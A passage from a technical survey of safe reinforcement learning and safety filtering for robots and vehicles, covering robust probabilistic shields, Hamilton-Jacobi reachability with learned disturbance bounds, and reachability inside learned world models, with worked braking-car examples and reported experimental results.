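In practice, the shield has to use estimated probabilities. Suppose the robot reaches the edge in 60 of 200 trials of the shortcut, and falls in 4 of 200 trials of backing away. The point estimates are the 30% and 2% in the table, so the estimated risk of a fall is 0.6% and the shield allows the shortcut. But the 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 37% for the first probability and about 0.6% to 5% for the second. At the upper ends of both intervals, the risk is 0.37 × 5%, or about 1.9%, so a shield that accounts for the uncertainty blocks the shortcut.

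Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this worst case into the backward calculation. At each step, the calculation finds the probabilities within the intervals that make each action most dangerous, then picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, the calculation never underestimates the risk.

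They compared this robust shield with one that treats point estimates as exact, on two versions each of a streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pacman game, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shield often failed to reach the required probability of safety, even though its agents earned high rewards. The robust shield met the requirement wherever they could build it. Its agents earned less at first, but their rewards approached those of agents using a shield with the true probabilities as the data grew. On a Pacman game with slippery movement, small samples gave such wide intervals that no policy could meet the requirement, so they could not build the robust shield. The safety measurements are fairly coarse, since each evaluation used 15 episodes and three training runs.

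If backing away from the edge makes the delivery robot fall 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance of seeing no falls in 50 trials. The point-estimate shield would then treat the action as free of risk. The backward calculation makes this worse because it always picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, so it favours actions whose risk the data happen to understate, which is a form of model exploitation.

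Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also limit the total risk, by giving the agent a budget that it carries from state to state. Suppose the probabilities in the table are exact, and the robot has a budget of 1% and takes the shortcut. It has a 30% chance of ending up at the edge, where it needs a budget of 2%, so this case uses 0.3 × 2% = 0.6%. The remaining 0.4% covers the 70% of cases in which the robot stays in the corridor, so its budget there is 0.4% / 0.7, or about 0.57%. A second shortcut would need 0.6%, so the robot can take it only some of the time, at random, and otherwise has to take the detour.

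Their shield is minimally restrictive in theory, meaning that it rules out almost no policy that meets the limit under the worst-case probabilities. But the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as which action to take. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier shield that divides a budget in this way, and gave both methods the true probabilities. RECREG, which uses a simpler rule, earned more reward on all four tasks. On the gridworld with bombs, for example, it scored 26 and ProbShield scored 19.

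### What a clean record can certify

Suppose a robot has tried an action 200 times without a failure. The point estimate of the failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the rate is p, the chance of 200 safe trials in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

A shield with a threshold of 1% therefore still blocks the action. The bound falls below 1% only when (0.99)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which takes 299 trials without a failure. One failure raises this to 473 trials. A threshold of 0.01% requires almost 30,000 trials without a failure.

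Even a fairly safe action will often fail this test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, there is a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials.

Real shields need still more data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use intervals that bound each probability from both sides, which raises the upper bound after 200 clean trials to 1.8% and the number of clean trials needed to meet a 1% threshold to 368. Their method also requires all the intervals to be correct at once. In a model with 1,000 transitions, 95% overall confidence allows each interval only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, which raises the number of trials needed to about 1,055.

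Trials without failures never prove that failure is impossible. One solution is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, so that after enough trials the shield can rule out transitions that have never occurred. Another is to use prior knowledge of which transitions are possible. For example, an engineer might know that a robot can slip by one square but not by ten.

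Essentially the same formula gives both the 299 trials and the 46,000 simulated runs in statistical model-predictive shielding. Simulations are easy to repeat, but they can certify an action only within the model. Trials on the real machine also test whether the model is right, but each one risks a real failure.

### Blocked actions produce no data

With no trials, the upper bound on an action's failure rate is 100%, so a robust shield blocks any untried action unless all the alternatives look equally bad. The agent then never collects data on that action, and the shield can keep blocking it even if it is safe.

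In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield during training. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, so it counts the ones it observes. By default, the shield uses these counts to recalculate its probability intervals and risks every 1,000 episodes. It allows an action if the worst-case chance of failing in the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets that limit, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

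To fix this, they let the agent pick a random action from the full list, including blocked ones, at 5% of steps. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better ones.

This exploration is slow and risky. If a state has four actions, the agent tries a particular blocked action on only 1.25% of its visits to that state, so 299 trials take about 24,000 visits. If the action's true failure rate is 5%, those trials will cause about 15 failures.

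The adaptive shield still helped overall. In an environment where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99% of episodes without a shield and in 4% with the adaptive one. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the crash rate was similar, but the agent earned more than twice the reward.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably improve it. The table gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the final policies in three of the environments.

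| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9, 12.9% unsafe | −10.7, 9.7% unsafe | −2.3, 0.0% unsafe |
| 1,000 | 14.9, 8.3% unsafe | 5.3, 4.5% unsafe | 8.3, 3.9% unsafe |
| 2,000 | 14.7, 7.0% unsafe | 6.1, 4.0% unsafe | 12.9, 8.2% unsafe |

In a fourth environment, updating every 250 or 500 episodes earned much more reward than updating less often. Brorholt and colleagues found no update interval that was best in every environment. Each update changes which actions the agent is allowed to take, so its reward can drop until it adapts. Early updates also use less data, which may commit the agent to whatever route it tried first.

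Something like this happened in the aircraft environment, where an agent had to avoid another plane. The agent first found an imperfect route, and its repeated visits narrowed the risk intervals along it. Other routes still had wide intervals, so the robust shield rated the familiar route as safer and kept the agent on it, even though a better one may have existed. The robust shields did not produce the safer policies in this environment. An optimistic shield, which uses the lower end of each risk interval, lets the agent try unfamiliar actions until the data indicate that they are too risky. However, it gives up protection at the start of training, when it has the least data about the environment.

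The agent can avoid some of these risky trials if data from one state also inform the shield about others. A Gaussian process does this through its kernel. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Its shield starts from a small set of safe states, runs the backward calculation with confidence bounds on the learned weights, and enlarges the set as data arrive. However, the guarantee covers one set chosen in advance. If the shield uses the same data to search for a larger set and to certify it, or updates the set repeatedly, the guarantee no longer applies without a further check.

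Sharing data lets a machine learn about a dangerous manoeuvre in a safe place. A car can measure its braking on an empty road and use the results to predict whether it can stop in front of a wall, without 299 trials in front of the wall. This works only if the car brakes the same way in both places.

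## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with uncertain dynamics

For every state of a continuous system, Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability calculates how far from failure the system would stay if it acted as safely as possible while everything uncertain went as badly as possible. It isn't limited to testing one backup policy, as model-predictive shielding is, and it doesn't need a finite list of states, as a shield built from a table of risks does. The engineer has to specify how badly things can go, which is the hard part when the model is learned.

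### The best achievable worst margin

The safety value function V(x) is, as before, the smallest margin the system will ever reach from state x under the best safety policy. The margin in state x is l(x), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the braking car, l is the distance to the wall.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the period. The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin later. If action u takes the system from x to f(x, u), and the period has K steps, then

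V(x, K) = l(x) and V(x, k) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u), k + 1) }.

Suppose the car is 8 m from the wall, travelling at 10 m/s, and brakes at 5 m/s². After one second it is 0.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s. After two seconds it would stop 2 m beyond the wall's surface, so that state has value −2. The value one second earlier is min{0.5, −2} = −2, and the value at the start is min{8, −2} = −2. No other action does better, so the recursion agrees with the earlier formula for this car, V = d − v²/10.

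With ever shorter time steps, the recursion becomes a differential equation:

min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) } = 0.

Here f is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V is the vector of slopes of V in each direction. Either the worst moment is now, so V equals l, or the best action keeps V constant as the system moves. For the car, V changes at a rate of −v + v·a/5 when it brakes at a m/s². This rate is zero under full braking, while coasting at 10 m/s loses 10 m of margin every second.

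### The disturbance as an opponent

A learned or simplified model misses part of the real dynamics. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, collect everything it misses in a disturbance δ(x), which is unknown but lies in a set Δ(x) that can differ from state to state. The calculation then treats the disturbance as an opponent that always picks the most harmful value in the set:

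V(x, k) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over δ in Δ(x) of V(f(x, u, δ), k + 1) }.

The continuous version is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. It treats a disturbance, such as a wet road, as an opponent, because a policy that can cope with the worst disturbance can cope with every milder one. As Paudel and Borquez (2026) explain in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, the opponent may react to the controller's actions so far but cannot anticipate future ones.

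### Intervening only at the edge

The resulting safety filter leaves the main controller alone while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the filter applies the safest action, the one that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V. This keeps the system safe because the state moves continuously, so it cannot leave the safe set without crossing the boundary, where the safest action keeps V from falling. A real filter checks the state at intervals, so it has to act slightly before V reaches zero.

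The filter could also make the smallest correction that keeps V from falling. Fisac and colleagues prefer the safest action because it gains the most margin, which helps if the model is wrong.

A filter like this need not reduce an agent's final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen, et al., 2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with a perfect filter can earn as much long-run reward as the best policy that never fails. This is because the filter blocks only actions that would leave the largest safe set, and a policy that never fails can't take those actions. On simulated Safety Gymnasium tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered ones. But the theorem assumes that the filter uses the exact largest safe set. With an uncertain model, the computed set is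 usually smaller, and how much reward the agent loses depends on the error bound.

### Where the error bound goes

The car from the braking example is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall, and the last 12 m of road before the wall has a wet patch. The car's model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s², but the true deceleration on the patch is 2.5 m/s².

If the engineer allows for a shortfall of up to 2.5 m/s² everywhere, the worst-case deceleration is 2.5 m/s² on the whole road. The stopping distance is 100/5 = 20 m, so braking must start 20 m from the wall.

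If the engineer allows for the shortfall only on the patch, the car may enter the patch at any speed from which it can stop within 12 m. This requires v²/5 ≤ 12, or a speed of at most about 7.7 m/s. Slowing from 10 to 7.7 m/s on dry road takes (100 − 60)/10 = 4 m, so braking must start 16 m from the wall. If the car may not enter the patch at all, braking must start 22 m from the wall, as calculated earlier.

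The last column of the table shows what happens if the engineer has the patch in the wrong place and it really covers the last 16 m. The figures in that column are for a car that brakes fully once it starts braking.

| Assumed shortfall | Braking starts | If the wet stretch is 16 m long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |
| Up to 2.5 m/s², on the patch only | 16 m | Hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
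| Up to 2.5 m/s², everywhere | 20 m | Stops 4 m short |
| Patch forbidden | 22 m | Stops 8 m short |

The car, wall and brakes are the same in every row, so the differences in braking point come from where the engineer allows the model to be wrong. The 16 m answer interferes least, but it relies on knowing both where the patch is and how slippery it can be. The 20 m answer relies only on the size of the shortfall. Forbidding the patch doesn't require knowing how slippery it is, but it keeps the car off the patch at any speed, whereas under either of the other two bounds a car moving at 1 m/s could continue until it was 0.2 m from the wall.

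### Learning the bound from data

Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes*, learned a bound that varies with the state. Fisac and colleagues later built the method into their general framework, which works as follows:

1. The robot measures its acceleration and subtracts the model's prediction. The difference is a sample of the disturbance at that state.
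2. A Gaussian process fits these samples and returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state.
3. The bound Δ(x) is the interval from μ(x) − zσ(x) to μ(x) + zσ(x), where z = 1.96 gives 95% confidence.
4. A solver recomputes V and the safety policy with the new bound.

Suppose the car's braking on dry road falls short by 0.2 m/s² on average, with a σ of 0.1, so the interval there runs from about 0 to 0.4 m/s². There are no data on the patch, so the mean is zero and σ returns to its starting value, say 1.28, which gives an interval of ±2.5 m/s². The car must now start braking about 16.3 m from the wall. The interval is wide where it should be, without anyone having marked the patch. But if the car has braked there in dry weather and the model has no input for wetness, the interval on the patch will be narrow and wrong.

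A higher confidence level widens the bound and shrinks the safe set, possibly to nothing, while a lower one gives the controller more freedom but makes the bound more likely to fail. The 95% confidence level applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds at every state is lower.

The bound doesn't have to be correct everywhere. To reach the failure set from a state with V = 3, the system has to pass through every value between 3 and 0. If the bound is correct at all states with V = 2, for example, the safety policy can keep V from falling any further, even if the bound is wrong closer to the failure set. Fisac and colleagues prove this for every non-negative level of V. But the filter has to determine at which level the bound can be trusted, and intervene before V falls below it.

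### Checking the bound in flight

Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes, and the bound may turn out to be wrong in the meantime, so the framework checks the bound against incoming measurements. λ(x) is the probability, given all the data so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the bound used to compute V. If λ falls below a threshold, the safety policy takes over even if V is still positive.

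Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s², and new measurements move the estimated disturbance to 1.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The upper limit is now only one standard deviation away, so λ is about 84%. If the threshold is 90%, the robot retreats towards states with a higher V. The main controller resumes control if confidence recovers.

This local test guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the safety policy can keep V from falling at the current moment. A stronger version calculates the probability that the bound holds along an entire level set of V, but the numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues considered could handle only about 25 points at a time.

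Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors learning to follow a changing target height. The safety model had two states, height and vertical speed, and the vehicle had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m.

The first experiment used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². The learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so it initially let the quadrotor fall. When the vehicle reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The filter kept overriding the controller for a while, which slowed learning because the data contained little information about what the controller's own commands would have done. After about a minute, the quadrotor was roughly following its target, and it never crashed.

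In the second experiment, the quadrotor learned its own disturbance bound. After 10 seconds of data, the new bound was too narrow and the safe set too large. The quadrotor then measured disturbances close to the bound, and the confidence check repeatedly stopped it from descending. A bound based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene again.

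The third experiment used a lighter quadrotor, a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², and a fan on the floor that was switched on about 45 seconds into the flight. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, whereas with the check it detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

The check is a reactive trigger, unlike the test on V, which is anticipatory. A reactive trigger worked for the fan because the fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the first signs appeared while there was still room to climb. The same check would come too late for the braking car, because the wet patch has its full effect from the first metre.

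Recomputing the safe set faster reduces the need to retreat to a smaller one. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes this retreat as fast but overly conservative, and reports that measurement noise alone sometimes triggered it. In a simulated quadrotor task, its method updated the safe set in 0.13 seconds on average while conditions stayed the same, compared with 2.60 seconds for a full recomputation.

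### Replacing the grid with a neural network

Standard solvers store V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the two-state quadrotor model needs 10,000 values, a six-state model a trillion, and an eight-state model ten thousand trillion. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, considers grids generally impractical above about six states, although some larger systems can be split into smaller parts.

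DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Training pushes the left-hand side of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation towards zero at randomly sampled states and times. The correct V makes it zero everywhere, so training needs no examples of correct values. Memory and training time depend mainly on how complicated V is, instead of growing exponentially with the number of state variables. Later versions add simulated trajectories to guide training, or build the condition V = l at the end of the period into the network.

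The method does not guarantee that V has the correct sign. A network can satisfy the equation closely on average and still assign a small positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Paudel and Borquez measured this error on part of a six-state problem that they could also solve on a grid. Their network marked 4–5% of the unsafe set as safe at most noise levels, and 8.5% at the lowest noise level.

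One partial remedy is to limit the errors the network can make. V can never exceed the current margin l, so *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* calculates l directly and trains the network to predict only how much to subtract. The network therefore can't mark a detected obstacle as safe, but it can still misjudge the states that lead to a collision. The thesis applies learned safety functions to systems with up to 13 state variables.

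Engineers can use sampling to try to recover a guarantee for the whole set. They draw random states whose predicted V is above some threshold, simulate the learned safety policy from each, and raise the threshold if any run fails. If 299 fresh states produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the states above the threshold are unsafe. This guarantee limits the share of unsafe states but doesn't identify them, and it holds only for the simulated dynamics. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, add that such methods usually cover one set of dynamics and constraints, so a network meant for many conditions needs further treatment.

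### Learning the value from experience

Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid the grid, but the backward recursion is a poor learning rule over an infinite horizon. Suppose an agent initially guesses that V is −100 everywhere. The update is min{l, −100}, which is still −100 wherever the margin l is larger than that. The agent learns nothing because its wrong guess already satisfies the equation.

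Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where γ is between 0 and 1. Each update now mixes in some of the present margin. If l is 5 everywhere and γ is 0.9, the guess of −100 becomes 0.5 − 90 = −89.5. Its distance from the right answer shrinks from 105 to 94.5, and every further update shrinks it by another tenth. An update that brings any two guesses closer together in this way is a contraction, and it has only one solution. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, obtain the same property from a related formula.

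Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can then learn V, or an action-dependent version Q(x, u), from recorded transitions without a dynamics model. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for another discounted formula that the learned solution converges to the solution of the matching differential equation as the time step shrinks.

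Discounting gives less weight to failures further in the future, so it can make an unsafe state appear safe. Take the doomed car at 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall, with one-second steps. Its true value is −2. With γ = 0.9, the value one second later is 0.05 − 1.8 = −1.75, and the value now is 0.8 − 1.575 ≈ −0.8, which is still correctly negative. With γ = 0.8, the two values are −1.5 and 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, so the filter would classify the car as safe even though an unavoidable crash is little more than a second away. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces this error, but each update then corrects less of a wrong estimate.

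The learned function therefore loses its guarantee twice, through discounting and through the network's approximation error. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, try to restore it after training. They check two conditions for every state-action pair that the network marks as safe:

- The current state is outside the failure set.
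- In the next state, at least one action is also marked as safe.

If both conditions hold everywhere, a system that starts with a safe pair can always continue with another safe pair, however inaccurate the network's values are. An optimisation program searches for counterexamples, and Li and colleagues retrain the network on any it finds. They verified networks for four small simulated tasks, including a unicycle and a robot arm, and each had a substantial safe set. With a standard network, the verified safe set was empty on all four tasks.

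The filter and the learning rule work without a dynamics model, but the proof requires one because the second condition involves the next state. If that model is learned, the proof applies only to the model, not to the machine it approximates. The tests also used deterministic dynamics with no opposing disturbance.

### One value function for many conditions

A value function computed for a dry road is wrong on a wet one, and training a new network while driving takes too long. Sahin and colleagues therefore trained one network for a range of conditions. Its inputs are the eight states of a car model, the track boundaries ahead, the friction coefficient and the size of the disturbance. At each step, the filter checks 129 candidate actions and, among those that keep V from falling too fast, picks the one closest to the driver's. If there are none, a learned recovery policy takes over.

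In simulation, the network kept the car inside the track on 11 unfamiliar layouts at every friction level tested from 0.4 to 2.0 when the filter received the correct friction. It intervened at most 1.2 percentage points more often than networks trained for the specific layout. With a network trained only for a friction of 0.92, the car left the track in every run at friction levels of 0.4 and 0.6.

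Supplying the wrong friction to the flexible network was also dangerous. Errors of about 0.1 did no harm. With a true friction of 0.92, assuming 0.72 led to violations in 40% of runs, and assuming 1.12 led to violations in 43%. At errors of 0.3, about 90% of runs failed whether the assumed friction was too high or too low. On a more slippery surface, with a true friction of 0.72, overestimating friction was worse than underestimating it. Assuming 0.92 caused 73% of runs to fail, compared with 17% when assuming 0.52.

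Assuming too little grip could cause accidents because the filter treats one wrong value as exact, so it mispredicts how the car will respond to its corrections. The cautious bounds in the braking example added distance but did not cause accidents, because they were ranges that included the true deceleration. Sahin and colleagues also tested a filter that takes the lowest V over a 10% band on either side of the assumed friction. It had no violations in tests where the band was centred on the true value, though it slowed the car slightly more in most of them.

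They then installed the filter in a full-scale electric car on a closed, dry test area. A professional driver tried to leave the marked corridor at up to 20.8 m/s, with accelerations close to 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car stayed inside the corridor in every session. It also stayed inside when the filter assumed friction values between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92. The road tests did not include 0.72 and 1.12, the first values that failed in simulation.

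These results are unusually strong for a learned value function on a real machine, but Sahin and colleagues call the function uncertified, meaning it has no formal guarantee. "Inside" refers to the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a violation.

### When the state is also uncertain

All the calculations so far assume that the robot knows its state. A real robot estimates its state from noisy sensors, and a safety filter applied to the estimate can intervene too late when the robot is closer to danger than the estimate indicates. Paudel and Borquez therefore compute V over both the estimate and its uncertainty.

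The method enlarges the failure set by κ standard deviations of the position estimate in its most uncertain direction. It also lets the opponent choose how far each new measurement departs from the expected one, within a limit that also scales with κ. V then accounts for how the estimate may shift and its uncertainty grow along the trajectory. With κ = 3 and a two-dimensional position, the true position is outside the original failure set with probability at least 98.9% at any moment when V is positive.

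They compared filters in three simulations with deliberately large sensor noise. In the first, an evader had to avoid a pursuer. In the second, a quadrotor flew past an obstacle. In the third, a car measured its position using a beacon, and the measurements became less accurate with distance. The table gives collision rates with κ = 3.

| Task | Ordinary HJ filter | With largest fixed margin | Estimation-aware filter |
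|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 24–30% | 4–7% | 0.1–2.5% |
| Quadrotor | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Car with beacon | 61% | 0% | 0% |

A large fixed margin also prevented collisions in two of the tasks, but it interfered more. In the beacon task, it was active in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter, which widened its margin only as the car moved away from the beacon. In the pursuit, the estimation-aware filter intervened in at least 91% of runs, although only 25–31% of runs without a filter ended in a collision.

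The 98.9% applies to each moment separately, so the chance of getting through a whole run could be much lower. The figure also depends on the position error being Gaussian and the robot estimating its own uncertainty correctly. The simulations used known equations of motion, with bounded wind in the quadrotor task. A robot with a learned dynamics model would also need a bound on the model's error, and each additional disturbance gives the opponent more power and shrinks the safe set.

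## Reachability computed inside a learned world model

All the value functions so far start from a margin that an engineer can write down, such as the distance to a wall, but many failures have no such formula. Suppose a robot arm must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Describing this task in equations would require the position of every sweet, most of which the cameras can't see, and a model of how the sweets, the soft bag and the gripper push against each other. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether any sweets have spilled onto the table.

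*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) defines failure with labelled images and computes the safety value function in the latent space of a world model. When a robot arm handles an open bag of sweets, the value function has to turn negative before any sweets fall, because once the arm has yanked the closed end of the bag upwards, they will fall out whatever it does next.

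### How LatentSafe works

The method, LatentSafe, replaces each ingredient of the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation with a learned one:

1. A world model takes the place of the known dynamics, with a latent state z computed from camera images.
2. A failure classifier ℓ(z) returns a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures. It takes the place of the margin.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns a value function V(z) and a fallback policy from rollouts of the world model.
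4. While the robot is running, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action leads to. If V is above a small threshold there, the action passes. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

The classifier learns from images that a person has labelled safe or failed. A safe image adds max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) to the training loss, and a failed one adds max(0, δ + ℓ(z)). With δ = 1, a safe image that scores 1.5 adds nothing, one that scores 0.2 adds 0.8, and one that scores −0.5 adds 1.5. Without δ, the classifier could reach zero loss by scoring every image zero. For the sweets task, the labeller only had to mark the first failed frame of each recording, which took about 2.5 hours for 1,300 recordings.

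A score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any physical distance, so only the sign of V has a clear meaning. In practice, Nakamura and colleagues set the filter's threshold above zero to allow for errors and delays, using 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a real arm.

LatentSafe computes the value function with the discounted safety Bellman equation from the previous section, using ℓ(z) as the margin and the world model's prediction as the next state. Unlike the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, this equation has no opponent. If the world model predicts several possible next states, LatentSafe averages their values, although an engineer could use the worst value among several samples instead.

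All this training happens in simulated rollouts, which researchers often call the model's imagination, so the robot doesn't have to cause any spills beyond those already in the data. Each rollout starts from a recorded image. In the simplest test, rollouts lasted only 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

### Tests of LatentSafe

The simplest test used a simulated car that drives at a constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle. This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid. LatentSafe learned from images of 2,000 random drives and classified 97.6% of states correctly as safe or unsafe. A comparison method that learned using the car's true position and equations of motion classified 98.0% correctly. Of 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, LatentSafe's fallback policy avoided it from 240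 and the comparison method's from 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the red blocks lay flat. The value function had turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

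The arm's task policy was trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over, but it still knocked them over in 18 of 50 runs. LatentSafe reduced this to 10, and the arm lifted the green block in the other 40. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks an action if its estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold. When they lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the number of runs in which the arm knocked blocks over fell from 14 to 11, but the number left unfinished rose from 2 to 35. Fifty runs are too few to rank the failure rates with confidence, but the jump in unfinished runs shows that this filter was very sensitive to its threshold.

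The last test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles sweets. The data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. When a person steered the arm remotely, the filter stopped a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed a side-to-side swing, and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The same filter then reduced spills by a policy that had learned from demonstrations to lift the bag by its closed end. The demonstrators had sealed the opening so that nothing could fall out. With an unsealed bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4 runs, it spilled only one sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

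The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, neither of which was in the data. But it failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer, more papery bags. With one kind, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the transition model had no data on how they move.

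### How missing data can look safe

A gap in the data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. In one version of the car test, the training data contained no right turns, so LatentSafe was too cautious. It classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

Seo and colleagues demonstrate the opposite mistake with a similar car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. When they simulated driving the car into the rectangle, the world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place elsewhere. The model had learned to produce scenes like those in its training data, which never showed the car inside the rectangle.

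The jump corrupts the value function. Suppose the car is about to enter the rectangle, its present state scores 0.6, and the state after the imaginary jump has a value of 0.8. If we ignore discounting, the recursion gives V = min{0.6, 0.8} = 0.6, so the filter lets the car drive in.

An overoptimistic prediction for an unfamiliar action can also hide failures that the model predicts accurately for familiar ones, which is a form of model exploitation within the safety calculation. Suppose the car is about to hit the grey circle and its current state has a value of 0.2. Two familiar actions lead to values of −0.5 and −0.3, and for a third, unfamiliar action the model predicts a jump to a state worth 0.8. The recursion uses the best action, so V is min{0.2, 0.8} = 0.2 instead of −0.3. The fallback policy also picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it will choose the third action,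 for which the model's prediction is least reliable.

### Adding uncertainty to the state

UNISafe, the method that Seo and colleagues propose, adds a number u to the latent state. It measures the epistemic uncertainty of the transition that led there. The margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. In the example with the grey circle, let κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and suppose the jump has an uncertainty of 1.1. Its value is then at most −0.6. The best remaining action is worth −0.3, so the filter correctly treats the state as unsafe.

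The uncertainty has to describe the transition, because the state after the jump looks ordinary. One test used 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden area. When the detector checked only whether the predicted state resembled the data, the resulting value function recognised 56% of the unsafe states. This rose to 87% when the same kind of detector also used the action, and to 95% with UNISafe's own measure.

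UNISafe keeps one world model fixed and trains an ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state, with ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm. Training several world models instead would take a lot of compute and, in the experience of Seo and colleagues, works less well. Predicting a step and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. However, the small networks' disagreement may not match the world model's errors.

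### The Jensen-Rényi divergence

UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence to turn the networks' predictions into one number. The divergence is the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the predictions pooled into one distribution, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Noise that every network predicts raises both terms, while disagreement raises only the first.

The pooled distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, whose ordinary entropy has no exact formula. Seo and colleagues therefore use a variant, the quadratic Rényi entropy −log ∫ p(z)² dz, which does have one. In one dimension, if all K networks predict the same noise variance σ², the divergence is

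u = −log[ (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)²/4σ²) ],

where μᵢ is the mean that network i predicts.

The five networks that predict the braking car's speed have a noise variance of 0.0025. On dry road, their means lie between 9.49 and 9.51 m/s, and u is 0.008. On wet road, their means lie between 9.5 and 9.9 m/s, and u is 1.13. The largest possible u for five networks is log 5, or about 1.61.

Suppose the networks give the same five wet-road means on a surface so uneven that the noise variance is 0.25. The variance of the means is still 0.02, but u drops to 0.04 because the disagreement is small compared with the noise. This keeps the filter from avoiding places just because they are noisy. However, like the ratio G in UPSi, u can be low even where a network lacks data, if that network overestimates the noise.

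### Calibrating the threshold on whole trajectories

The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, but the basic method doesn't fit here because successive steps of one recording depend on each other. UNISafe therefore treats each held-out recording as a single data point. For a block-stacking game on a real arm, the procedure was:

1. For each of 30 held-out recordings, find the level of uncertainty that at most 10% of its steps exceed.
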